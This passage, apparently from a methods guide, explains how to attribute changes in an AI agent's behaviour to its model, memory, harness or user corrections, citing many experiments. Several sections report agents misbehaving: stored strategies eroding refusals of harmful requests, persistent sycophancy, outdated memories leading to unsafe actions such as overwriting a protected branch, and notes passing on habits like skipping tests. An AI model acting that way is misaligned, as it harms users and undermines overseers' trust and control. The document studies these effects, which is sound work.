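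The largest interruption in the raw scores came when a second regular reviewer joined on 21 May. This reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first, which made Zara's progress seem to stall. Because both reviewers scored the same nine batches, Zhang and Esposito could estimate the difference in strictness and remove it. The adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August. Support tickets provided a separate check, with tickets about technical issues as the comparison series. From May, tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to that series.

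The adjusted scores also moved a good deal between the logged changes. Zhang and Esposito therefore describe reliability as a state that wanders from week to week:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ + *g*(*e*ₜ) + *η*ₜ

Here *θ*ₜ is the agent's reliability in week *t*, *g*(*e*ₜ) is the effect of deliberate repairs, and *η*ₜ is movement that the company's records don't explain. When an agent's reliability drifts like this, the uncertainty about it grows every week after a measurement. For Zara, after about five weeks the uncertainty was as large as the biggest difference observed around a logged change, though this estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden movements.

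This is a problem for segmented regression, which assumes that the trend before a change would have continued. If an agent's behavior wanders, a projection of that trend becomes unreliable within weeks, and a jump at a logged change means little unless it is larger than the jumps between changes. Zara's schedule would also have been too crowded for the method. Three events require eight coefficients, and there were only 13 complete batches. The two July changes were 13 days apart, so only about one batch could fit between them, which is too few to estimate a trend. To use the design, the company would have had to score interviews more often or wait longer between changes.

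## Separating model from memory with frozen copies

When an agent's model and memory have both changed, its logs lack two of the four combinations: the old model with the new memory, and the new model with the old memory. The earlier example of the new model and the added instruction line had the same gap. To run the missing combinations, the developer needs frozen copies, which are copies of the agent that keep one part, such as its memory or model version, fixed for comparison. If she has saved the old memory and can still access the old model, she can give the same tasks to all four versions of her agent, using the same harness and settings.

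Suppose she copied her memory folder in June, when she used Opus 4.8, and in December wants to know why Opus 5 with her current memory does worse. These success rates are invented.

| | Old memory | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 83% |
| New model | 74% | 70% |

The total change is 70 − 80 = −10 points. The new model alone lowers success by 6 points (74 − 80), and the new memory alone raises it by 3 (83 − 80). If these effects simply added up, the new agent would succeed on 77 percent of tasks. It succeeds on 70 percent, and the missing 7 points are the interaction:

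interaction = 70 − 74 − 83 + 80 = −7

An interaction means the effect of the memory depends on the model. Here the new notes raise the old model's score by 3 points and lower the new model's by 4. That could happen if the notes contain workarounds that compensate for Opus 4.8's mistakes but hinder Opus 5.

Interactions are hard to measure because the noise in all four rates adds up. If each version got different tasks, the developer would need about 1,100 runs per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this interaction. Using the same tasks for all four versions lowers that number.

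### Dividing the blame

As with the instruction line, the model's share of the 10-point drop depends on which change she counts first.

| Counted first | Model's share | Memory's share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 74 − 80 = −6 | 70 − 74 = −4 |
| Memory | 70 − 83 = −13 | 83 − 80 = +3 |
| Average of both orders | −9.5 | −0.5 |

Every row adds up to −10. Bank analysts face the same problem when they explain why two forecasts differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes their usual method, which replaces one input at a time. This method accounts for the whole gap, but the share assigned to each input can be very different if the inputs are replaced in a different order. According to *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023), there is no theoretical reason to prefer any particular order.

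The last row of the table is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each change's contribution over all possible orders. With two changes, each gets its effect alone plus half the interaction, so the model's share is −6 − 3.5 = −9.5 and the memory's is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) lists the rule's attractive properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable changes get equal shares, and a change that never makes a difference gets zero. If the outcome is the sum of two scores, each change's share of the outcome is also the sum of its shares for the two scores.

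The Shapley value divides a total fairly, but it doesn't predict the result of anything the developer could do. Restoring the old model while keeping the new memory would gain 13 points, not 9.5. The memory's share of −0.5 makes the new memory look harmless, but restoring the old memory under the new model would gain 4 points. Splitting the 7-point interaction equally is also a convention, since the data show only that the two changes caused it together. The four rates are therefore more useful than the two shares, and any report that gives the shares should also give the rates.

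The shares also depend on the period. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) shows that shares for two successive changes need not add up to the shares for the whole period. If the developer analyzed June to September and then September to December, the model's two shares might not add up to its share for June to December. The longer analysis uses combinations that the shorter ones don't, such as the June model with the December memory.

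The method extends to more than two changes, but each additional change doubles the number of versions to test. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components with a small model. On 100 math problems, the agent scored 24 percent with all five components, 43 percent with only tools, reasoning and reflection, and 22 percent with tools alone. Planning lowered the score by an average of 5.7 points, as measured by its Shapley value. The 43 percent is probably somewhat high, because it is the best of 32 results on a small test. Still, the gap between it and the score with all five components suggests that components can interfere with each other enough to cancel most of their benefit.

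### Models that read each other's notes

The closest published experiment to the four-version design is in Goyal and Ray's *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026). Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each wrote notes on the same 48 scripted histories. Each model then answered 160 questions per history, once from its own notes and once from the other's. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training.

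| Model answering | Notes by Llama | Notes by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 33.9% | 47.2% |

Goyal and Ray emphasize that the direction of the switch matters. Llama gained 9.9 points from using the other model's notes and Qwen lost 13.3, so an average over both directions would hide two large effects. More simply, the table suggests that Qwen's notes were better for both models. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6 percent of the necessary evidence, compared with 64.5 percent for Llama's. For an upgrade from Llama to Qwen with rewritten notes, the Shapley value attributes +11.6 points to the notes and −2.0 to the answering model. Someone who saw only the overall gain of 9.6 points might have concluded that the new model was better at answering.

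Opus 5 wrote some of the notes in the developer's December memory. If it writes bad notes, her test will lead her to blame the memory, although the model is the underlying cause. In their experiment, Goyal and Ray avoided this problem by giving both writers the same history. The developer could have both models write notes from the same saved session logs, then test each set.

Other experiments found that the effect of memory depends on the model. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) gave Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same stored memories for 143 tasks about digital building plans. A file-based memory worked best with Gemini, while a product called Mem0 worked best with Grok. The paper's explanation is that Gemini searched the memory several times more often. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5's notes raised Mistral Large's success rate from 6.4 to 28.9 percent, and Mistral's notes raised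 Sonnet's from 24.8 to 31.4 percent. A weaker model's notes can help a stronger one, so notes from an older model aren't necessarily holding the developer's agent back.

### Running the old agent again

The developer can keep a copy of the agent's memory for as long as she likes, but the provider decides how long she can use the old model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It says Opus 4.8 will remain available until at least 28 May 2027, so she still has time to run all four versions. Opus 4.5's last day before retirement is 21 January 2027. Amazon's and Google's cloud services can set different dates.

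OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It will shut down the GPT-5 and o3 snapshots on 11 December 2026. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that retirements cut researchers off from models they need for comparisons. It preserves the weights and hopes to make old models available again, but hasn't said when.

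The safest time to test is while both the old and new models are available. People are most likely to overlook the old model with the new memory, because nobody uses that combination in ordinary work. If time is short, the developer should test the old model with both memories before testing the new model.

An old model may also need different API settings from a new one. Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject any temperature other than the default, so a test can't run both Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 at temperature 0. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one model rejected a temperature of 0, the test harness hid the error, and every task failed while the log looked plausible. Reading a few transcripts from each version would catch such a failure before anyone blames the model.

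The agent may write new notes during a test, so the developer has to restore the frozen copy before every run. If she takes test tasks from her October work, the December memory may contain their solutions, which would make it look better than it is. She should use tasks that appear in neither memory, or remove notes about the test tasks from both copies.

### When the harness changes too

Harness updates are frequent enough to spoil a comparison between models. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding harness Qwen Code on 50 tasks, using the same model throughout. Success rates did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. They note that users who complain of a decline after such updates usually blame the model.

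Existing benchmark results often can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyzed results on SWE-bench Verified, where 93 models had run in only one harness and 39 harnesses had run only one model. Where models and harnesses overlapped, the model accounted for 81 percent of the variation in ability, the harness for 14 percent and the particular pairing for 5 percent. These shares come from comparing many different models, so the harness could matter relatively more in an upgrade between two similar ones.

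Jayaram and colleagues nearly made this mistake when they compared their memory system with a rival called ACE. With the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, their agent completed 89.3 percent of tasks and the ACE agent completed 80.4 percent. But the agents used different prompt templates, and without memory they scored 79.8 and 72.0 percent. The memory systems added similar amounts, 9.5 and 8.4 points.

The developer can use one harness version for all four combinations if it supports both models. This removes the effect of harness updates, but the old model in a new harness is not quite the agent she used in June. To measure the harness as well, she would need eight combinations. She should also run each combination several times, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) does for every pairing of model and harness, to separate interactions from ordinary variation between runs.

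### Replaying recorded work

Her saved sessions can supply realistic tasks. Restarting a task from the beginning works if she can restore the project to the state it was in when the task began. Switching to a new model partway through a recorded session is riskier, because once the new model does something different from what was recorded, the rest of the recording can become irrelevant.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly this happens. The study took coding sessions by one of two small Qwen models, rebuilt the project as it stood 30 or 70 percent of the way through, and let either the same model or the other one continue. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the recording in about three quarters of cases. When the same model continued, its first action differed in 6 percent of cases for one model and 35 percent for the other. After an early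 switch, only 3 to 8 percent of the remaining recorded steps still matched what the agent would have encountered. The effect on success is less clear because the models solved at most 3 percent of tasks even without a switch. Five outcomes changed after a switch, and none changed in 359 continuations by the same model.

Replay is easier to justify for a single response. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's response and generates a new one with a model it plans to release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains how the company uses the rate of bad behavior in these new responses to forecast the rate in real use, then checks the forecast after release. The developer could similarly cut off old sessions just before the agent decided whether to run the tests, and have each version generate the next action. She would learn how the versions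 handle the same decision, but not how often each would reach that point or what state the code would be in by then.

Some tasks aren't safe to repeat. An agent that sends invoices can't send each one four times, so it needs to be tested in a simulated environment. AppWorld, the benchmark that Jayaram and colleagues used, simulates about a hundred people and nine applications, including email and payments. Building something similar for one company's systems takes work, and an agent may behave differently in the simulation than with real customers.

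### Randomizing live sessions

The developer can avoid replay by comparing the versions during her normal work. For each session, her software picks one of the four versions at random. Hard tasks and busy weeks then affect all versions equally on average, so nobody has to measure them. The software should pick the version after she has written her request and, if possible, hide the choice from her. Otherwise she might save difficult work for the version she trusts. Each task runs on only one version, so the comparison is less precise than if every version were given the same tasks.

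Each version also needs its own memory. If Opus 5 writes a note on Monday and Opus 4.8 reads it on Tuesday, each model's results partly reflect the other's work. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem in recommendation systems. When two algorithms learn from shared data, one can benefit from what the other discovers. In a large test by country, one algorithm promoted recently published content. Viewers in countries without that algorithm still engaged more with recent content if their country's viewing overlapped more with that of countries that had it.

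One remedy is to let each algorithm learn only from its own users. The developer would keep a separate memory for each model, but each memory would grow from only part of her work. Brennan and colleagues warn that a loss of data can hurt one algorithm more than the other. Giving the models equal numbers of sessions reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

An evaluator can measure the immediate effect of changing the model by restoring the same frozen memory before every session. To measure the longer-term effect, including the effect of the notes each model writes, she can let each model keep its own memory, but this effect may take months to appear.

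### Switching versions by time block

A team that shares one agent may not be able to run several versions at once. It can instead use a switchback experiment, which switches the whole system between versions from one block of time to the next. Researchers used the design in the 1930s and 1940s to compare diets for dairy cows. Ride-hailing companies now use it because a pricing rule applied to some drivers also affects others in the city.

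The main difficulty is carryover, an effect of one block that continues into the next. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) assumes that carryover lasts at most *m* periods, and uses an outcome only if the same version was running in that period and the *m* periods before it. If a team chose a version by coin flip every day and carryover lasted two days, only about a quarter of the days would count, because three flips in a row must match. Longer blocks waste fewer days but provide fewer independent comparisons. The worst-case error is smallest when the team flips a fair coin every *m* periods and makes the first and last blocks twice as long.

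The number of blocks matters more than the number of sessions. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the design can produce many observations from few independent assignments. Four blocks allow only 16 schedules of two versions. Swapping the versions in every block gives a difference of the same size, so an exact two-sided test can't produce a p-value below 2 in 16, or 12.5 percent, even with a thousand sessions per block. With six blocks, the minimum is about 3 percent.

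Another way to reduce carryover is to discard the data from a burn-in period after each switch. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, show that this can greatly reduce the error if the influence of the past fades exponentially. Their assumption explicitly excludes effects that accumulate or persist. An agent's memory can produce both kinds. A note from the first block may load in every later session until someone deletes it, so no burn-in period is long enough to remove its effect.

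*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading results can be when one model inherits another's history. The experiment alternated a weaker and a stronger model over four blocks of related tasks, passed on the full history at each switch, and scored the last three blocks. The stronger model therefore handled two of the scored blocks when it went second, but only one when it went first. Yet with two Qwen models on shopping tasks, the agent completed 45.6 percent of the scored tasks when the stronger model went first and 23.5 percent when the weaker one did. Starting with the stronger model also gave the better result in six of the other seven combinations of models and tasks.

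Some of this carryover came from the tasks, because a bad early purchase can spoil later ones. But the models also picked up each other's habits. In experiments with a single switch, the larger Qwen model normally mentioned verification more often than the smaller one, but did so almost as rarely after inheriting the smaller model's history. When Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, performance still tended to move toward the previous model's level.

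Summarizing the weaker model's history before passing it on reduced the problem. When the weaker Qwen model went first, summarizing raised the shopping score from 23.5 to 32.3 percent. Claude Code's notes are closer to summaries than to full transcripts, so they may carry over fewer habits, but a note such as "skip the slow tests" would pass on a habit directly.

*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises against the design when carryover is large or the system changes quickly. Both conditions apply to an agent with a shared memory and almost daily harness updates. A team that still needs time blocks can restore the same memory at the start of each block and keep the harness version fixed. Some carryover will remain in the project, because each model has to work with the code the previous one left.

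## Experiments that edit, revert or delete an agent's memory

Swapping an agent's whole memory, as in the two-by-two design, shows the combined effect of its notes. To find out which note matters, the developer can change or delete one note, keep everything else fixed and rerun the same tasks.

### How a stored note reaches behavior

A note affects an agent only if its text, or something derived from it, is in the prompt when the model decides what to do. *D2ACCI* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) divides the path from conversation to answer into stages. The memory system extracts facts from a conversation, stores them, retrieves some of them for a new request, filters out any that are out of date and puts the rest in the prompt. The model then answers.

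An agent's memory system can lose a fact at any stage. In one example, the agent couldn't name the breed of a man's second dog because the system had merged three records about his dogs into one that said only that he had dogs. Retrieval still worked, ranking the merged record first. Requiring records to be more similar before merging them recovered 4.48 points of accuracy.

Systems also differ in what they pass to the model. According to *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), some insert retrieved snippets, some a compact summary, and some a user profile along with search results. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines of its auto memory into each session, so an edit below that point has no effect unless the agent reads further.

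Deleting records from an agent's memory can have very different effects. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of robot-control models, clearing the records of a first attempt at a shell game left the success rate on the second attempt unchanged at 86.5 percent. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes. The world starts with enough blocks for two towers, but an agent can make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough to shatter it. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two. Its scores on three other goals didn't change, although five runs per goal may be too few to detect a small effect.

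### Restoring a self-description but keeping the memory

Reverting a change to an agent may not remove what the agent stored while the change was active. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) calls this a ratchet and describes it in terms of five changeable layers of an agent.

| Layer | Contents | How well people can observe it | Governance load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model's weights | Only through behavior | 0.07 |
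| Post-training alignment | Defaults and refusals learned in later training | Only through behavior | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | Character files and role prompts | Well: they can read, compare and restore it | 0.02 |
| Memory | Stored experience and the rules for retrieving it | Partly: they can read it, but its influence is unclear | 0.61 |
| Weight modification | Fine-tuning that the agent's own behavior feeds into | Very poorly | 0.90 |

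The governance load is a score for how hard a layer is to oversee:

load = change rate × influence on behavior × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

Tallam chose the inputs by judgment to illustrate the argument, so the scores aren't measurements.

The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini with two self-descriptions. The baseline required the agent to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, and the edited version required it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. Tallam built up memory in the agent with the edited description by repeatedly sending it messages from a user who wanted speed and confidence. The agent's software selected which interactions to store. The agent then gave advice on five tasks: an emergency security patch, a suspicious payment, a possible data breach, a vendor contract and an urgent software fix. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7.

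| Condition | Description | Memory | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Edited trait | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Baseline | None | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Yes | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Baseline | Yes | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

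The edited trait is the decisive, low-caveat style. After Tallam restored the baseline description and kept the memory, the share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The same calculation gives 0.65 for bias to action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, so the size of the residual depends on the measure.

These four conditions form a two-by-two design. Memory raised the trait score by 3.4 points under the baseline description but added nothing under the edited one, where the score was already at the top of the scale. The 0.68 means that memory alone was enough to produce about two thirds of the full 5-point shift. It isn't memory's share of the change, because the edited description alone produced the whole shift.

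That memory may have had little to do with the edited description. One of the user's messages asked the agent to remember that its team valued speed over completeness. An agent that had kept the careful description throughout might have stored the same request and answered in the same way, but Tallam didn't test one. If such an agent had also scored about 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect, and the residual would have come only from the agent following its user's request.

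The study is also small, with five tasks and one small model, and it reports no margins of error. The judge came from the same model family as the agent, and it saw the agent's current self-description next to each answer. That description was the same for the control and reverted answers but different for the edited ones, which could have widened the 5-point gap between control and edited answers in the denominator.

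### Whether any added text would do the same

Tallam then ran a pilot without a judge, collecting 240 responses from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 across ten tasks, three random seeds and the same four conditions. Tallam measured the distance between each response's embedding and that of the control response to the same task.

| Average distance from control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
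| Edit only | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edit and memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Reverted | 0.149 | 0.145 |

For GPT-4o mini, a reverted response was on average 0.78 times as far from the control as the response with both the edit and the memory (95 percent interval 0.72 to 0.85). For Haiku, the ratio was 0.80 (0.74 to 0.85). Both were well above the 0.30 threshold that Tallam had set two days earlier. A second measure, based on character edits, gave 0.92 and 0.95, but it is sensitive to length, and GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition and 575 after the revert.

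Tallam acknowledges a rival explanation, that any change to the context can greatly alter a response. The pilot's design favors this explanation. The agent's memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers. No tested model had written them, and they were the same whichever description the agent had, so they could not contain any trace of the edited description. The reverted agent was the original agent with 50 unrelated items in its prompt, and the brief style of those items may explain why its answers became shorter.

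The pilot also lacks a null test. Tallam compared each control response with itself, which always gives a distance of zero, rather than with control responses to the same task from the other seeds.

Tallam has planned a larger factorial study of 2,700 responses but reports no results from it. One new condition both restores the agent's description and clears its memory. This must return the agent to baseline, because the model's API keeps nothing between calls and the same description with an empty memory gives the model exactly the same input as the control. As Tallam points out, any remaining difference is sampling noise. The condition can test whether the software has cleared everything, but not whether the residual came from what the memory contained.

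The other new condition is more informative because it replaces the memory with meaningless filler of the same length. If the filler changes the responses as much as the memory does, the memory's content isn't responsible for the change.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) ran a similar control on coding agents. It inserted a few sentences about someone's mother, the weather and a cat where useful notes would normally go. Three models had success rates 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points lower with this text than without it, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The passage was shorter than real notes, so a longer one might do more harm. Irrelevant text can change an answer's wording without changing whether the task succeeds, so embedding distance is a poor measure of harm.

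### Memories that change safety-relevant choices

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of whether the content of memories affects an agent's behavior, beyond the mere presence of memories. They gave eight models 105 professional tasks that required a tool call, and compared results with no memory, neutral memories, and memories of a personal trait such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories matched the trait memories in length, format and level of detail. In one scenario, the agent had to merge a large product catalog for a user who liked to skim novels. A biased agent might choose "quick" over "comprehensive" validation because of that habit, even though it is no reason to do so.

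The outcome was the share of critical settings that were worse with memory than without it. Neutral memories worsened 5 to 12 percent of them, depending on the model, and biased memories worsened 38 to 83 percent. The effect persisted with three common memory systems, which often stored a preference without the personal context that would have shown it was irrelevant.

These rates describe a worst case, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised each scenario to maximize the effect on GPT-5.2. However, most of the other models showed larger effects, so the result isn't specific to GPT-5.2. Some of the effect came from words shared by a memory and a setting, such as "quick". When they paired tasks with memories written for other tasks, the effect was 85 percent as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent as large for GPT-5.4.

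An agent's memories of its own work can also weaken its refusals. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B on harmful requests, with and without strategies drawn from earlier tasks. With the strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percent and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Because the comparison agent had no memory, the longer prompt could have caused some of this change, but the results with neutral memories in the previous experiment suggest that length alone would not have such a large effect.

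The evidence on sycophancy supports the same conclusion. In *PersistBench* (2026), turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, but about 30 percent of responses were still judged sycophantic. Some of those judgments may be wrong, because the judge model was given the user's stored beliefs even when memory was off. It could therefore mark a response as pandering to a belief that the tested model had not received.

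### What a deletion leaves behind

Deleting a record doesn't necessarily remove its content, because the agent may have copied it into a summary or be able to infer it from other records. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests this by giving an agent a secret code, letting it build its memory, and then deleting the original record. The benchmark compares this agent with one that never learned the code, so lucky guesses don't count as memory. Deleted codes could survive in stored text derived from the original, even when that text didn't repeat them word for word.

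*MemCut* (2026) tested whether 456 facts could still be recovered after deletion from three memory systems. The researchers deleted the passage in which a user disclosed each fact, along with records derived from it. The assistant's own accuracy on questions about the facts then fell by 12 to 50 points, which suggested that the deletion had worked, but 85 to 99 percent of the facts were still recoverable from the remaining text. When the researchers also found and deleted related passages, 48 to 86 percent remained recoverable.

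If the developer deletes a note and sees no change, the note may never have mattered, or the same instruction may have survived elsewhere. The tower experiment avoided this problem by erasing every mention of the technique. She could search all the files her agent reads, then check the full prompt of a test session to confirm that the instruction is gone.

Restoring a setting doesn't always restore the memory it affected. *CrystalMem* (2026) cut the storage limit of several memory systems to a quarter and then raised it again. Four existing systems recovered only 71 to 89 percent of their earlier capability, while the paper's own system recovered 98 percent. The likely reason for the shortfall is that raising the limit doesn't bring back what a system has discarded. If a harness update caused the developer's agent to delete notes, reversing the update wouldn't recover them without a backup.

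### Correcting one outdated record

A record that was once true can become harmful when it goes out of date. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose memory lists a project branch as unprotected. The policy has since changed, but the agent still tries to overwrite the branch's history.

One experiment used 150 cases, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main model. Each case had a correct and a corrupted version, which differed in only one memory record.

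| The target record | Correct and safe outcomes | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, with StateWise running | 93.3% | 0.0% |

Removing the bad record prevented most of the unsafe actions but did little to improve correctness, because the agent then lacked information it needed. Telling the agent to refresh its information didn't solve the problem either. In a related set of 150 cases, the agent refreshed it in 105 but was correct in only 42 percent of the 150.

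When the agent proposes an action that would change something, StateWise removes or alters one relevant record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, it depends on that record, so StateWise checks the record against the project, or asks the developer if only a person would know whether it is correct. StateWise then saves the correction, has the agent plan once more and checks the new action before allowing it.

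StateWise's score doesn't measure only the effect of repairing a record, because StateWise also runs other checks and a second round of planning. StateWise beat the agent with the correct record by 12.6 points, so some of the gain must come from these additional steps.

The repairs lasted into later tasks in a test of 32 four-task sequences, where only memory carried over between tasks. After StateWise had a chance to repair the record in the first task, the agent completed 92.7 percent of the later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 1.0 percent when the record stayed corrupted. *Magnolia* (2026) reports a smaller example, in which a computational chemistry agent kept copying an outdated setting from memory until someone corrected the stored entry. The agent then passed the task in full.

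Peng and colleagues also looked for the problem in a sample of 100 coding sessions from real use. A model found 60 possible cases in which the agent relied on outdated information, and they kept 40 after checking the cited passages and their order. Independent human reviewers haven't confirmed these cases. The controlled tests used simulated developer answers and one faulty record at a time, while a real memory may contain several faulty notes that contradict one another.

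The developer can use the same test without the full system. She can replay a saved session up to a questionable action, then have the model choose its next action several times with one note in memory and several times without it.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

An agent that writes a lesson after each success will store some lessons that work only in the original situation. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat each lesson as a hypothesis and try to refute it before storing it. Their method, FGSE, records when the lesson applies, what the agent should do, what result to expect and how to check it. In one example lesson, the agent should fill in both dates and select "round trip" when a user wants a return flight.

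The agent then tries the lesson temporarily. By default, it runs 8 tasks where the lesson should help, 16 designed to expose overuse and 16 that it could already do. For instance, a one-way booking that mentions two dates could expose overuse of the flight lesson. FGSE stores the lesson if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 3 points, fails on no more than 5 percent of the second and lowers the average score on the third by no more than 1 point. If the failures suggest that the lesson is merely too broad, FGSE narrows it once and tests it again.

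In one run, FGSE stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected 101 others that had passed the first test and that a system looking only for improvement would have kept. These rejected lessons failed on 22.8 percent of the tasks designed to expose overuse, compared with 1.3 percent for the stored ones. That gap is partly a result of the selection itself, since FGSE used the same kind of result to decide which lessons to store. Removing the overuse tests from the method provides better evidence. The share of stored lessons that were harmful then rose from 3.6 to 10.6 percent, and success on WebArena, a set of web tasks, fell from 39.8 to 37.4 percent.

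Sixteen tasks are few for this purpose. One failure is already 6.25 percent, so a lesson has to pass all 16, and a lesson that fails 17 percent of the time would still do so about once in 20 tries. Testing a lesson on 40 tasks, with and without it, takes 80 runs. That is too many for every note the developer's agent writes, but it might be worthwhile for a rule that her whole team will share. The method also needs tasks that can be checked automatically, so it can't easily test a lesson about tone or judgment.

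### Testing a change to the memory system

Liu and colleagues tested the software that manages memory in a similar way. They ran the same questions with one component on and with it off, then counted the questions that each version alone got right. McNemar's test uses these two counts to calculate how likely a difference at least this large would be by chance.

| Component | Questions | Right only with it | Right only without it | Change in accuracy | p-value |
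|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra fact extraction from long sessions | 1,540 | 90 | 50 | +2.71 points | 0.0009 |
| Retrieval of past session records | 500 | 28 | 9 | +3.67 points | 0.0026 |
| Filter for memories the user wants forgotten | 5,000 | 560 | 464 | +1.92 points | 0.0030 |
| Keyword search, first benchmark | 1,540 | 27 | 34 | −0.41 points | 0.44 |
| Keyword search, second benchmark | 500 | 17 | 12 | +1.00 point | 0.46 |

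Average scores supported dropping keyword search on the first benchmark and keeping it on the second, but neither result is conclusive, so it stays an optional feature under the D2ACCI rules. The rules also guard against drops in accuracy on particular kinds of question. Extra fact extraction helped overall but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on questions that combine several facts, so the team accepted it on the condition that they keep monitoring accuracy on those questions.

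Finding which stage failed requires a log of what the system stored, retrieved and put in the prompt. Two people labeled the causes of 60 failures, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.67. GPT-4o's agreement with one of them was 0.57 when it saw these logs and 0.26 when it saw only the answer and score. Without the logs, it marked 36 of the 60 causes as unresolved.

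The logs can also show that memory isn't the main problem. On a multiple-choice test of user preferences, an automatic analysis of 2,140 wrong answers attributed 57 percent to the model's final choice, 30 percent to the handling of constraints such as requests to forget, and 13 percent to retrieval. Only two errors came from a failure to store the information, so writing more notes would have done little to improve the score.

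### Which effects have support from several studies

Several independent experiments found that changing an agent's stored text can change what it does, even when its weights stay the same. The experiments cover game-playing, coding and professional tool use, with models from several companies. *AfterDeleteBench* and *MemCut* both found that information can remain after its source is deleted. Irrelevant preferences did much more harm than neutral memories in all eight models tested, but this result comes from one paper.

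The evidence that an edited self-description keeps affecting an agent after someone restores the original is much weaker. It rests on Tallam's five tasks, since the memory in the later pilot couldn't have carried the effect. Researchers could test for the effect with little effort by giving the same user messages to an agent whose description never changed. The evidence for StateWise, FGSE and D2ACCI comes from the teams that built them, mostly using benchmarks, so it is unclear how well any of them would manage a memory that one person's agent has built up over months.

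## Measuring the effect of user corrections

A user's correction, such as "you skipped the tests again, run them before you finish", can change an agent's behavior in three ways. The correction stays in the conversation, where the model reads it before each later action. The agent may also save a note that loads in later sessions, and many of the notes in an agent's memory start as complaints. Finally, the provider may train a new version of the model on similar exchanges, which changes the weights for everyone.

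| Route | When it acts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | From the next action to the end of the session | Continue the same task from the same point, with and without the correction |
| Memory | From the next session until someone changes the note | Give new tasks to agents with and without the note, and correct neither |
| Training | Hours to months later, for all users of the model | Assign users at random to the old or the new version |

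A user's correction can change an agent's later behavior through the conversation, the agent's memory, or training, so measuring the effect of one requires excluding the other two. If a user tells an agent to run the test suite and it keeps doing so for the rest of the session, the message in the conversation is enough to explain the change. Measuring the effect of memory therefore requires a new session, and measuring the effect of training also requires an empty memory.

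### Why corrections seem to work

People correct an agent after bad results, so regression to the mean, described earlier, can make a useless correction look effective. Suppose an agent handles 10 tasks a day and fails each with a probability of 20 percent. The developer writes a correction after any day with four or more failures, and her corrections have no effect at all. The probability of *k* failures in a day is

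P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 10. Four or more failures happen on about one day in eight, and those days average 4.3 failures. The failure rate is therefore 43 percent on the days that prompt a correction and 20 percent on the next day. Nine times out of ten, the next day is better than the one she complained about.

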